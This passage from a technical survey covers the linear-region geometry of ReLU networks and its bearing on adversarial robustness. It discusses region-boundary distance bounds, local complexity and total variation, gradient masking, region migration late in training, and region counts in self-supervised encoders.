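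Hanin and Rolnick show that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights and biases removes most of its linear pieces. But trained networks also have large radii and narrow regions. Even in the one-layer MNIST network that Croce and colleagues trained for wide regions, the Wong–Kolter relaxation certifies a radius more than three times as large as the one obtained from a single region. The gap seems much larger in their adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists most attacks although the verifiers certify none of its images. This evidence is weaker, because attacks can miss adversarial images.

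### How region distance shrinks as networks grow

Every hidden unit adds a hyperplane that might pass close to the input, so $d_B$ tends to fall as a network grows. Hanin and Rolnick prove that in random fully connected networks, the mean $l_2$ distance to the nearest region boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons $N$.

A short argument shows where the $1/N$ comes from. Write a unit's pre-activation as $z(x)-b$, where $b$ is its bias. The unit's hyperplane passes within $\epsilon$ of $x$ if

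$$|z(x)-b|\ \le\ \epsilon\,\|\nabla z(x)\|_2,$$

which means that $b$ falls in an interval of length $2\epsilon\|\nabla z(x)\|_2$. Two assumptions limit how often this happens:

- Given all the other parameters, the probability density of each bias is at most $C_{\text{bias}}$.
- The mean gradient norm of each unit is at most $C_{\text{grad}}$.

The value $z(x)$ depends on the weights and on earlier biases but not on $b$ itself. The probability for one unit is therefore at most $2\epsilon\,C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}}$, and adding up the units gives

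$$\Pr[d_B(x)\le\epsilon]\ \le\ 2\epsilon N\,C_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}}.$$

At $\epsilon=1/(4NC_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}})$ the right-hand side is $\frac12$, so the mean of $d_B$ is at least $1/(8NC_{\text{bias}}C_{\text{grad}})$.

For ReLU networks with the usual random initialization, Hanin and Rolnick bound $C_{\text{grad}}$ by an expression of the form $Ce^{C\sum_j 1/n_j}$, where $n_j$ is the width of layer $j$. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for deep, narrow networks.

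This is a *lower* bound, so it rules out a mean distance that shrinks faster than $1/N$ but does not prove that the distance shrinks at all. The evidence for shrinking is experimental. Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected MNIST networks of various shapes to between 95% and 98% accuracy and measured the distance at 10,000 random points with the same pixel means and variances as the data. The average stayed roughly between $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training. Points from the training and test sets gave similar results. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude.

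For a network with 1,024 hidden units, this range is 0.0004 to 0.0015. For the average distance to be 0.3, the $l_2$ radius at which Croce and colleagues test MNIST networks, the network could have at most five hidden units. A single-region certificate for an ordinarily trained network is therefore tiny, and it shrinks as the network grows, even if the true radius stays the same.

The distance also changes little during training. It rises quickly, then falls back more slowly, but its order of magnitude is the same at the end as at initialization, before the network has learned to classify anything. In ordinary networks, $d_B$ therefore mostly reflects the number of units.

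Hanin and Rolnick suggest that the typical distance to a region edge is a heuristic lower bound on the typical distance to an adversarial example, because two inputs in the same region are unlikely to have different classes. The bound holds for most inputs to ordinary networks, where region edges are usually much closer than decision hyperplanes, but it fails for the linear classifier above.

Training can change the constant considerably. The one-layer MMR network with 1,024 units has single-region certificates that average 0.22, more than a hundred times the $1.5/N$ prediction.

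### Local complexity

The region distance depends on one hyperplane, so it can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) defines a smoother quantity that measures how much region boundary lies near the data on average.

They consider networks with a single output and add independent Gaussian noise, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, to every bias. The noise shifts the region edges. Let $\mathcal B$ be the set of inputs where the network's gradient jumps, and let $B_\epsilon(x)$ be a ball of radius $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions. The density of region boundary at $x$ is

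$$f(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{vol}_{d-1}(\mathcal B\cap B_\epsilon(x))\big]}{\operatorname{vol}_d(B_\epsilon(x))},$$

where the expectation is over the noise. The local complexity (LC) is the average of $f(x)$ over the data distribution.

For a single neuron $v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(wx-\beta)$ with one input, the only kink is at $b/w$, where $b$ is the noisy bias. The density is $f(x)=|w|\,\rho(wx)$, where $\rho$ is the Gaussian density with mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $w=2$, $\beta=1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the kink is at $x=0.5$ without noise. The density is 7.98 there, 1.08 at $x=0.6$ and practically zero at $x=1$.

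For a whole network, the local complexity is a sum of similar terms over all hidden neurons:

$$\sum_i\ \mathbb E\Big[\|\nabla z_i(x)\|_2\ \rho_i\big(z_i(x)\big)\ \mathbb 1\{\text{neuron } i \text{ is good at } x\}\Big].$$

A neuron is "good" at $x$ if a path of active neurons connects it to the output, so its switching can affect the output. A neuron's term in the local complexity sum is large if its gradient is large and its pre-activation is within a few $\sigma$ of zero. The gradient's size and the pre-activation also determine the neuron's distance in $d_B$, but $d_B$ uses only the nearest neuron at one input, whereas local complexity sums over all neurons and averages over inputs.

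Unlike $d_B$, local complexity depends on the scale of the weights. If the data are uniform on $[0,1]$, the single neuron above has a local complexity of 1, since its kink almost always falls in this interval. Dividing $w$ and $\beta$ by 20 and multiplying $v$ by 20 leaves the function unchanged. But the same noise now moves the kink 20 times as far, often out of the interval, and the local complexity drops to 0.38. Rescaling the weights can therefore lower local complexity without changing robustness.

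### From local complexity to total variation

Patel and Montúfar connect local complexity to robustness through the total variation (TV), which they define as the average gradient norm of the network over the data and the bias noise. Rearranged, their bound is

$$\mathrm{TV}\ \le\ \frac{\max_l C_l}{L\,c_\eta}\Big(\mathrm{LC}+\bar\xi_\eta+B\,C_{\text{grad}}C_{\text{bias}}\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $C_l$ is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the network after layer $l$. $C_{\text{grad}}$ must now bound every neuron's gradient norm for all inputs in the data's support and all values of the noise. $C_{\text{bias}}=1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ is the peak of the noise density, $B$ is the expected number of neurons that are not good, and $\eta$ is any positive number.

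The proof first uses the chain rule to bound the network's gradient norm by $C_l$ times the sum of the gradient norms of the neurons in layer $l$. Summing over the layers bounds the total variation by the sum of all neurons' average gradient norms. The second step relates this sum to local complexity, which contains the same gradient norms, each multiplied by a bias density. This density is at least $c_\eta=C_{\text{bias}}e^{-\eta^2/2\sigma^2}$ when the pre-activation is within $\eta$ of zero, and the term $\bar\xi_\eta$ covers pre-activations farther from zero.

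The bound also assumes that the data have a density with compact support and that regions separated by one neuron have different slopes. The second assumption holds for generic weights. Patel and Montúfar measured $B$ as zero in fully connected networks of reasonable width.

The Lipschitz constants are the bound's main weakness. If they grow during training, local complexity can fall without the total variation falling. They also account for the scaling example, where dividing the hidden weights by 20 made $C_1$ 20 times larger. Patel and Montúfar acknowledge that the bound may not fully explain how local complexity and total variation move together in training.

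### Why a small average gradient does not protect a point

For networks with one input, Patel and Montúfar do obtain a guarantee at a point. Suppose that the score at $\bar x$ exceeds $\gamma$ and that the data density is at least $c_\epsilon$ everywhere within $\epsilon$ of $\bar x$. If the total variation $\mathrm{TV}$ is at most $c_\epsilon\gamma$, no adversarial example exists within $\epsilon$. An adversarial example there would require the score to fall from above $\gamma$ to zero, so the absolute slope would integrate to more than $\gamma$ along the way. Since the density is at least $c_\epsilon$ on that interval, the total variation would then exceed $c_\epsilon\gamma$.

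In two or more dimensions this argument fails because an adversarial pocket can be narrow in every direction. Take a score that equals 1 on the unit square except in a small pyramid-shaped dent around a point $x_0$:

$$F(z)=1-2\max\Big(0,\ 1-\frac{\|z-x_0\|_\infty}{r}\Big).$$

A ReLU network can exactly compute a score on the plane that is 1 everywhere except in a small square dent, where it falls linearly to $-1$ at the center $x_0$. An input at $l_\infty$ distance $r$ from $x_0$, on the edge of the dent, is only $r/2$ from the decision boundary. The gradient has norm $2/r$ inside the dent, but the dent's area is only $4r^2$, so the total variation for uniform data is $8r$. With $r=0.001$, the total variation is 0.008, even though some inputs are only 0.0005 from the decision boundary. The same dent would contribute 4 in one dimension, however narrow it was, but a vanishingly small amount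 in 784 dimensions.

Patel and Montúfar's general argument concerns attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method that repeatedly moves the input along the gradient of the loss and keeps it within the allowed radius. Small gradients make this search less effective, but that does not mean there are fewer adversarial examples. A network exhibits *gradient masking* when its gradients are of little use for finding adversarial examples that do exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out that adapting the attack to the defence often finds these examples with little difficulty.

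### Regions late in training

Experiments in Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, motivated this theory. "Grokking" usually means that a network starts to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. Humayun and colleagues report a similar delay for robustness under ordinary training, with accuracy under attack beginning to rise long after test accuracy has levelled off.

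They track a different measure that they also call local complexity. They choose 25 random perpendicular directions around an input and place two points along each, one on either side of the input, usually at distance 0.005. They then count the neurons whose pre-activation changes sign among these 50 points. This resembles the corner test of Lee and colleagues for the $l_1$ ball, but it covers only 25 directions instead of all 784 on MNIST. A count of zero therefore does not certify that the surrounding ball lies in one region.

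The count typically falls after initialization, rises until the network fits the training data, and then falls again. In a fully connected network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second decline and the rise in robustness both began after about 10,000 steps. Humayun and colleagues saw similar patterns in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and in a small language model.

Humayun and colleagues computed the exact regions on two-dimensional slices through the input space to find out where the edges go. Late in the training of an MNIST network, two squares near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two squares of the same size farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. They call this movement of edges toward the decision boundary *region migration*. The network's slope was also steepest near the boundary, which is consistent with a function that is nearly flat around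 the data and changes sharply between classes.

Batch normalization, which recentres and rescales each unit's pre-activations using the current batch, either removed the delayed robustness or postponed it considerably. Humayun and colleagues cite a proof that batch normalization places region edges as close to the training data as possible.

These results depend on attacks, and PGD can fail on a function that is flat near the data and steep at the boundary. Sharpening the transition between two classes does not move the decision boundary, so it can make PGD less effective without increasing any input's distance to that boundary. The CIFAR-10 result calls for particular caution because an ordinarily trained residual network ended with almost the same accuracy under attack as on clean images. The attacks in these experiments used $l_\infty$ radii of 0.03 or more, whereas attacks with a radius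 about a quarter as large nearly doubled the error of the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and colleagues had trained adversarially.

Masking is unlikely to explain all of the rise in accuracy under attack, because Humayun and colleagues also found it with AutoAttack, an ensemble of diverse attacks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* reports the same pattern under AutoAttack on MNIST, at a radius of 0.03. Computing exact radii with a complete verifier at several stages of training would distinguish between the two explanations, at least for small MNIST networks.

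### Cause or correlation

Even if robustness rises as regions migrate, the migration may not be the cause. Region edges alone cannot cause robustness, because adding or removing units that cancel each other can change the edges without changing the function. Any cause must involve the function's shape. If training makes the function flatter around the data, gradients there shrink and genuine kinks can remain only where the function still bends. Flattening would then explain both the migration and the resistance to attacks.

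Small weights could be another cause of both low local complexity and robustness. Patel and Montúfar prove that the smallest weights that can represent a network's function limit its local complexity. They also find that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, typically lowers local complexity. Small weights limit Lipschitz constants too. But in Humayun and colleagues' MNIST experiments, raising weight decay from 0 to 1 delayed robustness, so fewer edges near the data do not always come with earlier robustness.

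An intervention on trained networks gives more direct evidence. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* attributes region migration to a few very large entries in the hidden representations, which keep inputs away from the switching hyperplanes. The study set these entries to zero and measured Humayun and colleagues' count and the share of predictions, correct or not, that an attack leaves unchanged.

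| Model | Entries set to zero | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | none | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| GPT on Shakespeare | none | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483 |
| | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,256 |

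Setting the same number of randomly chosen entries to zero changed almost nothing, so the large entries matter. But setting the large entries to zero also lowers accuracy sharply, so it damages the function as a whole. This damage could make predictions unstable even if the region edges had no effect.

The ablation of MMR by Croce and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of regions, because it removes only the region term from training. Including the term consistently made robustness easier to prove, but attacks then had to move inputs farther on some networks and less far on others.

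Recent work shows that self-supervised learning can also produce large regions. Self-supervised methods learn an encoder without labels, for example by training it to give similar representations to two altered versions of an image. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted the regions of such encoders on a plane through three images. In the table, SupCon uses labels, while SimCLR and SimSiam do not.

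| Training | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| SupCon | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl describe the accuracies as comparable, but the self-supervised encoders are 4 to 9 points below the classifier. It is fairer to compare region counts at equal accuracy. When SupCon reached 83.7% on MNIST, it had 7,200 regions, still well above SimCLR's 4,297. Muthivhi and van Zyl treat the lower count as desirable and cite Croce and colleagues on robustness, but they did not test robustness themselves.

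They also deliberately made a SimSiam encoder fail by removing one of its components. Without that component, the encoder can satisfy its training objective by giving every image the same representation. By about step 150, only around 5% of the initial regions remained. A classifier built on such an encoder would assign every image to the same class, so it would be perfectly robust. A low region count is therefore informative only alongside accuracy.

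### Fewer kinks near the data

Keeping kinks away from the data makes robustness easier to prove but restricts what the network can fit near the data. The network is affine inside each region, so it cannot label three points along a line cat, dog, cat if they all lie in one region. To produce those labels, it needs at least one kink between the outer two points.

This restriction need not limit region distance more than the labels already limit the robustness radius. If neighbouring points on the line are a distance $s$ apart, placing the kinks midway between them gives every point a region distance of $s/2$. The decision boundary must also pass between neighbours with different labels, so at least one point in each such pair has a robustness radius of at most $s/2$.

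Kinks are harder to move away from the data when the input has more dimensions. A first-layer unit switches along a hyperplane that extends through the whole input space. To keep every region distance above $\rho$, this hyperplane must stay more than $\rho$ away from every training point. Either all the data lies on one side of it, in which case the unit adds no useful nonlinearity, or it passes through a gap at least $2\rho$ wide that splits the data set in two. Few directions are likely to have a gap that wide among 60,000 images.

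Deeper units have more freedom because their switching surfaces can bend around the data. Humayun and colleagues find that deeper layers contribute more to the large regions that form around training images. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) uses a related idea in a proof about networks that fit given labels robustly. The first part of the network is affine on a ball around each training point, so its kinks stay clear of the data, but the second part still needs kinks to assign the labels.

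Some experiments suggest that kinks can be moved without reducing accuracy. In the convolutional networks of Humayun and colleagues, test accuracy held steady while regions moved. The training penalty of Lee and colleagues increased the median region distance on MNIST fifteenfold without lowering accuracy. But both results concern very small distances. Humayun and colleagues counted edges within 0.005 of the data, and the median after the fifteenfold increase was only 0.009.

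Kinks appear to stay near the data longer when the fitting task is harder. Humayun and colleagues trained on MNIST images with random labels, which the network has to memorize one by one. Adding more images prolonged the phase in which kinks accumulate near the data and delayed their migration away from it.

At the radii that certificates are meant to cover, the loss of accuracy depends on the data set. Xiao and colleagues' penalty on unstable units reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it made proofs easier but lowered clean accuracy by about ten percentage points and also reduced accuracy under attack. This does not show that wide regions require such a loss, since a better training method might move the kinks with a smaller one.
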